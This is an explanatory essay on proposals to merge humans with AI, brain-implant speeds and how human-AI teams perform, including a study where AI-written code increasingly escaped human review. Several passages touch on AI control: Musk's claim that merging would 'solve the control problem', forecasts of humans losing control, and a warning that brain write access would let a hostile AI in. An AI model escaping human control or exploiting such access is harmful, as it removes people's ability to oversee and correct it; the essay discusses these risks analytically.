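Kurzweil told a conference in 2019 that in the 2030s people will connect the top layer of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, to computers in the cloud, according to COSM's *Tech Pioneer Ray Kurzweil*. Mediafax adds that tiny robots would enter the brain through its capillaries. In WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, Kurzweil says that the non-biological part of this hybrid intelligence will become dominant. His proposal therefore starts as a brain-computer interface and moves towards replacing biological intelligence. Even on the lower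 of his forecasts for 2045, an unenhanced brain would supply only about a millionth of its owner's intelligence, if intelligence can be added up in that way.

In September 2026, Ray Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a company that hopes to send nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them from a cap with magnetic coils. "Ultimately, we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain," he said at the announcement (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). The company has tested parts of the technology on mice, and the cap it showed was a mock-up.

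Two months earlier, Kurzweil Technologies' *Ray Kurzweil Unveils RAI* (2026) had introduced a "digital twin" that draws on Kurzweil's lifetime of knowledge and reasoning. RAI is a separate program that imitates Kurzweil and has no connection to his brain. Anyone who consults it is using an external tool.

Altman used the word more loosely. In *The Merge* (2017), he wrote that people might plug electrodes into their brains or "all just become really close friends with a chatbot". He believed the merge had started some years before, because phones direct what people do and search engines determine what they think. These examples fit poorly with his support for merging, because the algorithms pursue whatever goals their creators give them, and Altman complained that he found them very hard to resist. People and software can evidently become closely connected while their goals remain different.

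Hudson (2017) replied in *We're not in the merge* that Altman's version assumes the machines will want to bring people with them. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) agrees with Altman about the timing but finds it concerning, because people are getting used to a push to digitise everything, including humanity.

Altman has since entered the interface business. The Debrief's *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race*, citing the Financial Times, valued his company, Merge Labs, at $850 million before it had fully launched. OpenAI led an investment in it in January 2026, according to *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026), a blog post that accuses Altman of presenting investment pitches as predictions. He wrote his essay before this, so the business is not the reason for his view, but he now has a commercial interest in persuading others of it.

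Musk made his best-known statement on merging with machines in *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (Altman, 2016). When Altman asked what a good future with AI would look like, Musk said that people already have a digital extension of themselves in their phones and computers, but exchange information with it too slowly. He said a fast enough link to the brain would make each person an "AI human symbiote". If everyone who wanted this could have it, he argued, that would also "solve the control problem", and nobody would need to fear an evil dictator AI "because we are the AI, collectively".

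In that interview, Musk worried mainly that a dictator or a small group would seize a powerful AI, and less, at least at first, that an AI would act on its own. Giving everyone AI would do more to guard against such a seizure than to solve the alignment problem.

By 2017 Musk was also applying the idea to the alignment problem. Urban's Wait But Why essay on Musk's interface company, *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, quotes him as saying that the more an AI is "other", the more likely it is to turn on people. Musk thought that with a tight enough connection, the AI would feel like part of its user. Urban could imagine this only for moments at a time, and otherwise pictured a separate system that he was talking to. Musk also estimated that people without disabilities would be able to use such a device in eight to ten years, or between 2025 and 2027.

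Musk's more recent forecast is less optimistic about human control. In The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), an interview from July, he expects AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and humans to no longer be in control in ten. He proposes that rival laboratories review one another's most advanced models. This precaution is for AI systems that remain separate from people, the situation he had hoped merging would prevent.

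Musk has also described people and machines as already joined. In remarks collected by organism.earth, he calls Google and everyone connected to it "one giant cybernetic collective", because users program the system through their questions and answers. Urban has a similar idea, the "Human Colossus", in which humanity forms one very knowledgeable mind and each person is a neuron. People become part of this kind of collective without any change to their brains and without being asked for consent.

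### Four arguments for integration

The advocates offer several reasons for merging, and each reason requires a different form of it.

The argument from participation is that people should be part of whatever comes next. Vinge thought no law could stop the singularity, because each advance in automation gives a competitive advantage to whoever has it. The best outcome he could imagine from it was "that humans themselves would become their own successors". In Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*, Kurzweil draws the same conclusion from his idea of a merger: "it is we who will be doing those things". Taking part would also answer Chalmers's worry about the significance of human lives.

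People can participate using external tools as long as they direct the work, as they still do in AI research. Once AI can choose problems and solve them alone, people participate only if their own thinking helps determine what the superintelligence does. This requires a very close interface with the machine, an enhanced brain or an emulated one. Belonging to a society that counts as one system is not enough, because a member may have no say in what it does.

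Keeping pace with AI is mainly a matter of power. People dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, and Urban observes that much of the harm they do to animals is a side effect of pursuing their own ends. People who fell far behind AI could be harmed in the same way, even if no AI wished them ill. Musk told Urban that the alternative to merging was to be left behind "like a house cat or something", then added that this would be a good outcome. Being left behind in this way would be what Chalmers calls inferiority. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* applies the argument to society as a whole and expresses doubt that people can keep their "collective grasp on the world" without a faster fusion of man and machine.

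A brain-computer interface could help people keep up with machines if what slows people down is getting information into and out of the head. It would help much less if the problem is the speed of thought, and Chalmers concludes that people who want to match the machines will probably have to give up their biological brains entirely. When Urban raised the difference in thinking speed, Musk conceded that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but called it "directionally correct".

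Musk rejected genetic enhancement because a person takes twenty years to grow up. A laboratory that trained a new model every three months would produce 80 generations of models in that time. Genetic enhancement could keep people level with AI only if AI progressed very slowly.

The argument from values is that human aims are difficult to give to a machine, but people already have them. Chalmers expects an enhanced or emulated person to keep the same basic values, and although human values have flaws, people at least understand those flaws well. Enhancement and emulation have this advantage because they turn the person who holds the values into the superintelligence, whereas a tool or an interface may connect that person to an AI that got its aims from its own training.

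Vinge had hoped to find that intelligence amplification was clearly safer than AI, but he could not. He wrote that people have evolved to see competition as deadly, and that a creature built from scratch might be kinder than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". One of his reviewers warned that amplifying individuals would create a sinister elite. Chalmers also notes that designers might alter an emulation's values, and that good initial values may not survive every later generation. The safety argument for amplification gives a reason to prefer an enhanced human to an AI with unknown aims, but a much weaker reason to prefer one to an AI whose designers have succeeded in aligning it.

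The integration claim rests mainly on a different argument, that merging would leave no separate AI to oppose people. Altman reasons that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so everyone should want "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". In his interview with Altman, Musk draws a comparison with the brain. The cortex, which does the thinking, sometimes disagrees with the more instinctive limbic system, but he has never met anyone who wanted to get rid of either. If AI were a third layer of the same mind, disagreeing with it would be like wanting both to work and to put the work off. Dazed's *Braaains* more cautiously suggests that tying AI to human brains might be the only way to keep people from being left behind.

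This argument requires much more than the others. A chatbot remains a separate agent, however close the friendship. So does an AI connected through a slow interface, and Musk told Urban that with too little bandwidth the AI "is just going to go by itself". For the argument to work, either the connection must be so tight that the AI has no independent aims, or people must become the AI through emulation or replacement. No powerful AI can remain outside the arrangement. Musk accepted that this made timing important and did not want digital superintelligence to get too far ahead of the interface.

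Treating society as one system changes only how we count, even though it appears to satisfy these conditions immediately because every person and every AI is already part of society. Google's software and its users may belong to the same collective, but the software can still work against the users. Urban says his Colossus is built to create the future as quickly as possible, not to give the people who are part of it the best chance of a safe one.

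## Whether a brain interface could keep humans level with AI

Musk hopes a brain-computer interface will let humans keep up with AI, but that depends on slow communication being the main obstacle. Trials now show roughly how fast such an interface is, and research on human behaviour suggests how much speed a person could use.

### How a device reads the brain

A surgeon places Neuralink's N1 implant in the skull, and a robot inserts thin wires called threads into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. The electrodes pick up electrical pulses from nearby neurons. A program called a decoder uses these pulses to work out which movement the person is trying to make, and the computer carries out a matching command, such as moving a cursor.

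A paralysed participant trains the decoder by trying to move a hand while watching a cursor, and the decoder learns to match the brain activity to the intended movement. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which draws on the company's own publications, participants stop thinking about the hand within minutes and the cursor goes where they want.

Decoding speech works in much the same way, using the brain areas that control the mouth, tongue and vocal cords. Ta Nea's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026) describes how Neuralink trained a decoder for Kenneth Shock, who has ALS, a disease that gradually destroys muscle control. He spoke sentences aloud, then mouthed them silently, then said them only in his mind. The software turned his brain signals into phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, and then into words, which a computer spoke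 in a copy of his old voice. The Russian report *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026) explains that the user has to deliberately try to say something, and the device does not pick up stray thoughts or memories.

Blackrock Neurotech's Utah array, which researchers have implanted in people since 2004 according to MassDevice, also goes into the brain tissue. Synchron instead places its electrodes inside a blood vessel, which avoids piercing the brain but leaves them further from the neurons.

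### Why writing is harder than reading

A decoder can miss most of what the neurons are doing and still be useful, because it only has to pick out the overall trend, and the user can see the cursor going wrong and correct it. To write to the brain, a device has to stimulate neurons in a pattern that the brain will interpret as intended. Current from an electrode excites many neurons at once, and engineers don't know which pattern would stand for a given idea in a given person.

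Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains why more electrodes would not be enough to write physical skills into a brain. Copying a pianist's brain activity into another person would work only if it suited that person's hands, muscles, senses and way of correcting mistakes. People learn to ride a bicycle by wobbling, feeling the error and adjusting. Brain stimulation might speed up this process but could not easily replace it. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write purely factual knowledge into the brain.

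So far, devices that stimulate the nervous system have produced only simple sensations, and none has given anyone a fact or a skill. Cochlear implants stimulate the auditory nerve to let deaf people hear, and researchers have produced spots of light and feelings of touch by stimulating the cortex. Neuralink's planned Blindsight implant, which would stimulate the visual cortex of blind people, was still awaiting approval in January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

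Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) points out that every thread pushed into the cortex displaces tissue. The patent, granted in November 2026, proposes the gentler approach of laying laboratory-grown neurons on the surface of the brain, where they would grow into it. A camera or electrodes would read these neurons, and light would write to them. That might produce more precise connections, but the device would still need a way to determine what to write.

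### What the implants can do

Fewer than 100 people worldwide had an implanted brain interface in 2025, according to The Debrief. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by late November. That month, it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved Neuralink's first pivotal trial, the kind a company uses to seek permission to sell a device. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the trial will test whether people with ALS can control digital devices by thought, and whether the implant is safe over the long term.

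unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026) adds that participants should expect to commit about 24 months and that the FDA may take another 12 to 18 months to review an application. Neuralink would therefore probably not be able to sell the device in the United States before late 2029, and then only to severely paralysed people. Musk had expected people without disabilities to have access by 2027 at the latest. China has moved faster and approved an implant called NEO, from the company Neuracle, in March 2026, according to the blog Live in the Future.

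Researchers usually measure cursor control in bits per second. The participant clicks on a highlighted square in a grid of N squares, and the score is

log<sub>2</sub>(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / seconds

Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* gives rates of 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second for three volunteers in a 2017 Stanford study. *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Neuralink claimed a record of 11.32 bits per second. On a grid of 1,025 squares, where each correct click counts as 10 bits, that would be slightly more than one correct click a second.

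Typing and speech trials measure speed in words per minute. BrainGate, an academic research group, had two paralysed people type by trying to move their fingers. One reached 22 words per minute with 1.6 percent of words wrong, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. The table compares these results with other trials and with ordinary ways of communicating.

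| Method | Speed |
|---|---|
| Cursor, Stanford volunteers, 2017 | 1.4 to 3.7 bits per second |
| Cursor, Neuralink's first participant, July 2024 | 9.51 bits per second |
| Cursor, Neuralink's claimed record, October 2026 | 11.32 bits per second |
| Ordinary mouse, people without paralysis | 8 to 10 bits per second |
| Eye tracker, people with severe paralysis | 5 to 10 words per minute |
| Attempted finger movements, BrainGate | 22 words per minute, 1.6% of words wrong |
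| Imagined finger movements, Neuralink | up to 40 words per minute |
| Attempted speech, Stanford, 2023 | 62 words per minute, 23.8% of words wrong |
| Ordinary conversation | about 160 words per minute |

Even 22 words per minute is a great improvement for someone who would otherwise have to use an eye tracker, but everyone else would gain little. Neuralink's record for cursor control is 13 to 42 percent faster than an ordinary mouse, but its users type and speak more slowly than most people can without an implant. Neuralink hopes to reach 140 words per minute in its speech trial, which would still be slower than conversation.

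Paradromics claims a much higher rate for its Connexus device, over 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds. It says this is 10 to 20 times the rate of BrainGate's and Neuralink's devices and 100 to 200 times that of Synchron's. The benchmark is the company's own and appears to come from animals. It measures how much information the hardware can recover, so it does not show that a person could communicate at that speed. Merge Labs, which Altman backs, says it wants to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes, but it does not appear to have reported a speed in people.

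Implants can also fail. Weeks after Neuralink operated on its first participant, Noland Arbaugh, many of the implant's threads slipped out of his brain. Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient* reports his estimate that 85 percent came loose. Only 39 percent of the second participant's electrodes worked. Neuralink says it then made changes that improved the signal in 18 of the 20 participants after Arbaugh, and that the device has caused no serious adverse events. MDLinx's *New neuro tech lets patients type, talk, and game* reports that the FDA had earlier raised concerns about the battery, wires moving in the brain and the safety of removing the implant. It also quotes a specialist who is still waiting for a device that does not need a team of engineers to customise it for each patient.

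Neuralink has begun connecting its implant to AI. In one test, a participant could think "Hey Neuralink" and give a task to Grok, an AI agent from another of Musk's companies. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that Neuralink tried its new features with only one person and published no detailed figures for speed or accuracy. This is valuable for people who cannot move or speak, but Grok remains a separate program that receives instructions as it would from a keyboard.

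### Whether the connection is the bottleneck

Implants have proved useful to paralysed people at 10 bits per second, a tenth of the rate Vinge had in mind for stroke patients. He thought a million bits per second was possible through the optic nerve, which is roughly 90,000 times Neuralink's record, but that capacity would help people keep up with AI only if they could use it.

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. As Jiang explains, they count only the information that affects the outcome of a task. In typing, for example, they count which key someone presses but not how hard. English letters are fairly predictable from the ones before them, so each carries only about one bit. A very fast typist, at ten characters a second, therefore produces about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in very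 different tasks, although the senses take in about a billion bits per second.

Other methods give somewhat higher figures. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites research that puts speech at about 39 bits per second across 17 languages. Faster languages carry less information per syllable, so the rate stays about the same. If that is the right figure for deliberate communication, people could communicate about four times faster than Zheng and Meister estimate, but not a million times faster.

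The implant trials are consistent with this. In July 2024, with only about 15 percent of his electrodes active, Arbaugh set a record of 9.51 bits per second, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. That suggests the number of electrodes did not limit him. Neuralink's best score rose by 19 percent over the next two years, although Musk had predicted in 2024 that the company would beat the world record "by orders of magnitude in the years to come". The clicking test itself limits scores, since the user has to find each new target before choosing it, but most work with a computer has the same limit.

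In a published comment, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit of 10 bits per second seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which involves most of the neurons in the central nervous system. A skilled Rubik's cube player makes only a few decisions a second, but carrying out each one takes fine control of many muscles. If Sauerbrei and Pruszynski are right, an interface could carry far more than 10 bits per second when a person uses it to control a robotic arm. That would do little to help people keep up with AI in research or planning, which depend on deliberate decisions.

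A more promising reply is that people may think faster than they can express themselves. Zheng and Meister measured only behaviour, which passes through the body. Jiang agrees that a faster stream of plans or meanings might exist inside the brain and says only experiments can show how fast it is. He doubts it is faster by orders of magnitude, partly because brain rhythms have stayed much the same across mammals whose brain volumes differ by a factor of thousands. One possible explanation is that brains have to keep time with muscles, which work at similar speeds in all these animals. This evidence is suggestive, but it does not rule out faster thought in a brain that no longer has to control a body.

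Even if a device could read more, it would pick up some things the user did not mean to say. A word may be active in the brain because the person is reading it, considering it or trying not to say it. The user therefore has to confirm the decoder's output, which takes time. Prediction can reduce the work. Neuralink has shown a cursor that jumps to the intended target, and an AI that knows someone well could draft a whole letter for them to approve with one click. This may be the best way for people to control a great deal with very few bits. But the AI would then supply most of the content, and the person could approve it with an ordinary mouse instead of a brain interface.

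### Bostrom's objection

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom doubts that brain interfaces are a likely route to superintelligence. He argues that healthy people can get most of their benefits from devices outside the body, without the risks of brain surgery. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is highly adapted to interpreting them. Sending in more data would do little to speed up thought unless the parts of the brain that interpret it also improved.

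*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* puts the rate of text at about 18 bits per second, and the eye can carry more than 500,000 times as much. Readers are slow because understanding takes time, so a faster connection to the brain would not help them, though a better diagram may.

Bostrom also argues that brains, unlike computers, do not store information in a standard format. Each person develops their own way of representing higher-level ideas, so a device could not simply copy a thought into a brain from another brain or a computer. Recent decoding results complicate this a little. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that Neuralink moved a decoder from one participant to another with 99 percent of it unchanged, and that it outperformed the second participant's existing decoder. In *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder*,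 Miller, Bouchard and colleagues (2025) trained a single model on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and humans, which helped with eight decoding tasks. Signals for movement evidently have a good deal in common across brains, but signals for abstract ideas may not. Both experiments also only read from the brain.

A defender of interfaces could answer that Bostrom treats an interface as a way to carry data, while the goal is to add a new part to the brain. A device that extended working memory, the handful of things a person can keep in mind at once, could improve thinking without sending in more data from outside. The blogger niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, considers the possibility that interfaces might improve thinking as much as writing or computers did. Bostrom's argument about the eye doesn't rule this out. But such a device would have to read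 and write abstract thoughts continuously, whereas present implants read intended movements.

### How much a faster human would help

Suppose that people need to do 5 percent of a task, measured by how long it would take them to do all of it, and that AI does the rest 1,000 times faster. If the whole task used to take one day, it now takes

0.05 + 0.95/1,000 = 0.05095 days

This is about 20 times faster than before. The human part accounts for 98 percent of the remaining time, so making the AI even faster would hardly help. The table shows what happens if the human part speeds up instead.

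| Speed of the human part | Speed of the whole task | Advantage of AI working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20 times | 51 times faster |
| Doubled | 39 times | 26 times faster |
| 10 times | 168 times | 6 times faster |
| 100 times | 690 times | 1.4 times faster |
| No human part | 1,000 times | |

Doubling human speed would nearly double the speed of the whole task, a worthwhile gain, but the team would still be 26 times slower than an AI that can do everything itself. An interface would probably achieve less, because it speeds up only communication. If people spend a fifth of their part typing and reading and the rest thinking, even an instant connection would raise the speedup on the whole task only from 20 times to 24.

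niplav makes a similar argument about people who supervise AI. If an interface makes the supervisors twice as fast, the advantage disappears once the AI becomes twice as fast too. If AI's progress is measured by task length, which is not the same as speed, a single doubling of human ability would make up for only about four months of it at the recent pace. niplav still sees some use for interfaces in alignment research, such as giving AI better data on human values, but warns that write access to a brain would also give a hostile AI a way in.

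The calculation assumes that the human and AI parts happen one after the other, that the human share stays fixed, and that the AI working alone would do the human 5 percent just as well. A defender of interfaces could reject any of these assumptions.

The last of these is the most doubtful today. If people are involved to catch AI's mistakes, an AI working alone would produce bad results 1,000 times faster. This is a good reason to keep people involved for now, but it weakens as AI improves. According to an article in The Conversation, written in reply to Musk, people are likely to be useful at first for filling gaps in what machines can do, and then to contribute less and less.

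The human share of the task could also shrink. If people made only the most important decisions, 0.1 percent of the task instead of 5 percent, the whole task would run about 500 times faster without a brain interface. People would keep up by delegating more, but they would understand less of what the AI was doing.

AI may have to wait for experiments as well as people. If experiments limit AI to working 20 times faster than people, the team in the example is about 10 times faster than people alone, and AI alone is only twice as fast as the team. Doubling human speed would then close much of the gap. An interface is therefore most likely to keep people competitive in fields with slow experiments, such as biology, and least likely to do so in software research.

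Finally, a society could require human approval for certain decisions, even if this made them slower. Such a rule would preserve a role for people whether or not they had implants, but it would have to apply to every competitor, because any that ignored it would gain the full speed advantage of AI working alone.

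## How well humans and AI perform as teams

The speed calculation assumed that an AI working alone would do the human part of a task as well as a person does. Researchers can already test this with experiments on human-AI teams, such as a doctor who consults a chatbot or a programmer who checks an AI's code. The people in these teams have merged with machines only in the loosest of the five senses.

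### Augmentation and synergy

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two standards for team performance. A team achieves human augmentation if it does better than the person would alone, and human-AI synergy if it does better than either the person or the AI would alone.

Only synergy shows that the person still adds something. Suppose a person answers 60 percent of questions correctly and an AI answers 90 percent. If the person copies every answer from the AI, the team scores 90, a large improvement on 60, although the person contributed nothing. If the person sometimes overrules the AI's correct answers, the team might score 80. That is still augmentation, but the AI would have scored higher alone.

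Vaccaro and colleagues point out that augmentation is worth having where law, ethics or safety requires a person to make the decision, or where the AI's aims differ from human values. But augmentation is not evidence that people who work closely with AI will keep up with it.

### Chess teams

In 1993, when chess programs could already beat almost everyone, Vinge proposed that chess tournaments admit teams of humans and computers. He wanted to know whether a person could use the programs' power "to get something even better", which is a question about synergy.

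In 2005 the Playchess website held a "freestyle" tournament in which players could use any help they liked. About 50 teams entered the qualifier. Two versions of Hydra, a chess program running on far more powerful hardware than its rivals, competed, but neither reached the quarter-finals. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) describes how one of the quarter-finalists, the grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, beat the only unaided machine among the eight. He steered the game towards an ending in which the machine's own pawns blocked its bishop, a plan too long for programs of that time to calculate.

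Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the freestyle chess tournament with three ordinary computers and four commercial chess programs. Some of the grandmasters in the field had ratings 1,000 points higher, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Without computers, a player rated that far below an opponent would expect to score about one point in 300 games. Former world champion Garry Kasparov, quoted on the web page *The Rise and Fall*, concluded that a weak player with a machine can beat a strong player with a machine if the weak player has a better way of working with it. One tournament is limited evidence for that conclusion, and a team running the chess computer Hydra won the next one, according to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*.

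In correspondence chess, players have days to choose a move and may use computers. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes how this form of chess has changed. In one of his older games, the programs recommended a line that won a pawn but led to a certain draw, because the opponent could block the position. Edwards looked further ahead than the programs could and chose a different move, which won.

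Programs built on neural networks have since removed most of these opportunities. Edwards won the world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In another game, he spent 37 moves getting his opponent to advance one pawn. The game ended in a draw because finishing his plan would have taken more than 50 further moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules do not allow.

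The 34th final began in December 2024. According to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026), players had finished 54 percent of its games by August 2026, and all of them were draws. Players often agree to draws early, so the remaining games may still produce some wins. No program plays in the final without human help, so the results can't show directly whether people improve on the programs. But if some players still added much more than others, some of the finished games should have had a winner.

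### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, they divided each difference in performance by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores on the task varied. On average, teams achieved augmentation without synergy, performing 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than whichever partner was better alone.

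The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. Teams outperformed people alone by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better. Teams also did worse than the stronger partner alone when choosing between fixed options (−0.27). They seemed to do better when creating something, such as a text or an image (+0.19), but few experiments tested this and the difference could be due to chance.

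In more than 95 percent of the teams, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study, in which the AI was equally accurate on both. The last column below is a calculation of how often at least one partner would be right if their mistakes were unrelated.

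| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

In both tasks, a team that always knew whether to trust the person or the AI could easily have beaten the AI alone. People judging birds came close to that level of performance, but people judging hotel reviews did worse than if they had accepted every AI suggestion.

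### Whether newer models change the pattern

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that writes text and code. Across 420 papers, teams beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. This shortfall remains, but it has not clearly grown, since the margins of error of the 2024 and 2026 results overlap.

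Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the newer analysis included the AI working alone, so the rest cannot show whether the person added anything. AI agents also found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. The analysis covered only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the experiments probably used outdated models.

Medicine has some of the clearest individual results. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI helped doctors whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion.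 But according to *AI Consilium* (2026), the trial did not show that the teams were better than the AI alone.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) helps to explain why. Doctors who could consult GPT-5.4 did somewhat better than without it, but still worse than leading models working alone. Those who used it exchanged fewer than two messages with it on average, and they left many of its good recommendations out of their plans. Adding all of its recommendations to their own would have raised their scores above the model's, so the doctors evidently knew things the model had missed. However, this result was calculated after the trial, and no actual team performed that well.

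Doctors can also follow AI too readily. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors made a diagnosis and then saw an AI's suggestion. They corrected 35 to 47 percent of their mistakes, depending on the doctor, but sometimes changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one.

Human experts were still well ahead of AI systems in a public forecasting tournament cited in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025). But when people and models predicted how well new business ventures would do in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), the best model beat the best person, and combining their predictions did not improve on the model alone. The same was true of every other human-model pairing the researchers tried. The researchers combined predictions that had been made separately, so people and models might have done better if they had discussed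 the ventures with each other.

A weaker forecaster can still be useful, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out, if the two partners make different mistakes. Suppose they predict a number, such as next month's sales, and their errors are unrelated and not consistently too high or too low. If the AI's average squared error is a² and the person's is h², the average of their two predictions has a squared error of

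(a² + h²) / 4

The simple average has a lower squared error than the AI alone as long as the person's squared error, h², is less than three times the AI's, a². The person can therefore be much less accurate than the AI and still improve the forecast. If the AI keeps improving and the person does not, h² eventually exceeds that limit, and the simple average becomes worse than the AI alone. Giving the person less weight avoids this, but leaves little room for improvement. Once the AI's squared error is a tenth of the person's, the best weighting gives the person one-eleventh of the weight and reduces the squared error by only 9 percent compared with the AI alone.

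### Human review as the slow step in software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed the everyday work of 802 software developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the code.

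The company reached the target after ten months. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Developers chose when to start using AI, so some of the increase may have had other causes. He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and attributed a gain of about 1.5 times to AI. The pull requests did not get smaller, and longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the increase.

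The number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. If reviewers had kept their old workload and the company had reviewed the same share of changes, output could have grown only 1.5 times. Instead, the company let many changes through without human review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
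|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

He and colleagues see two results as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. However, these measures would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. The company also had generous AI budgets and many new projects, so most other companies should expect smaller gains.

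*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looks for the same trend in public AI projects. People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the typical rate for AI-written changes was about eight points lower. That gap disappears after adjusting for who contributed the changes. Among the contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50 percent before AI agents were in use to below 30 percent. Their rate was already low, so AI is only part of the reason their work gets so little review.

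### A shrinking share or a different job

One interpretation of these results is that the human share of useful work shrinks as models improve. Chess fits this interpretation well, and so does the finding that teams fall furthest short of their better member working alone when that member is the AI.

Alternatively, people could move to a different job, choosing the goals and judging the results. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) takes a similar view. It accepts that people have often made results worse on tasks where the AI was already stronger, but makes an exception for carefully designed teams. In the 2026 meta-analysis, teams did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task, although other features of those experiments may explain this.

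Chess can't settle the question, because its rules fix the goal and determine who won. Most experiments have the same limitation, since researchers choose the task and how to score it. Outside the laboratory, the choice of goal can matter more than how well anyone pursues it. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a bakery where AI improved the sales forecasts and reduced waste but total sales fell, so someone had to decide whether less waste was worth the lost sales.

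People at the software company showed little sign of shifting their effort to judgement. If they had, reviews should have become more thorough as AI wrote more of the code. Instead, the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month and approved twice as many without comment. Managers, whose job already included choosing goals, had the largest percentage increase in code output. The company could have given reviewers more time, but its target counted only completed changes, so it did not measure the loss of review.

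Researchers could get better evidence by giving the same tasks to teams using successive models and varying what people do. People would share the work in some teams, only choose the goal in others, and only check the result in the rest. If the benefit of including a person fell in all three roles as models improved, the human share would be shrinking, but if it fell only where people shared the work, they would still have a lasting role in choosing goals and checking results.

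Researchers could test what human checking adds by planting known errors in AI-written work and randomly assigning it to automated review alone or to automated review plus a human reviewer. If the human reviewers caught no further errors, their approval would be a formality. Choosing goals is harder to test, because somebody has to decide which goals were good. People and AI could each propose projects, and the people affected could later judge the results without knowing who had proposed what. Anthropic took an early step in this direction by comparing its models' research decisions with those of its staff, but a copy of Claude judged the decisions.

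## Enhanced brains and emulated brains

Enhancement would improve the biological brain itself, through genetic changes or drugs, whereas better tools and faster interfaces leave a person's own thinking unchanged. Whole brain emulation would copy a particular brain into a computer and then improve the copy.

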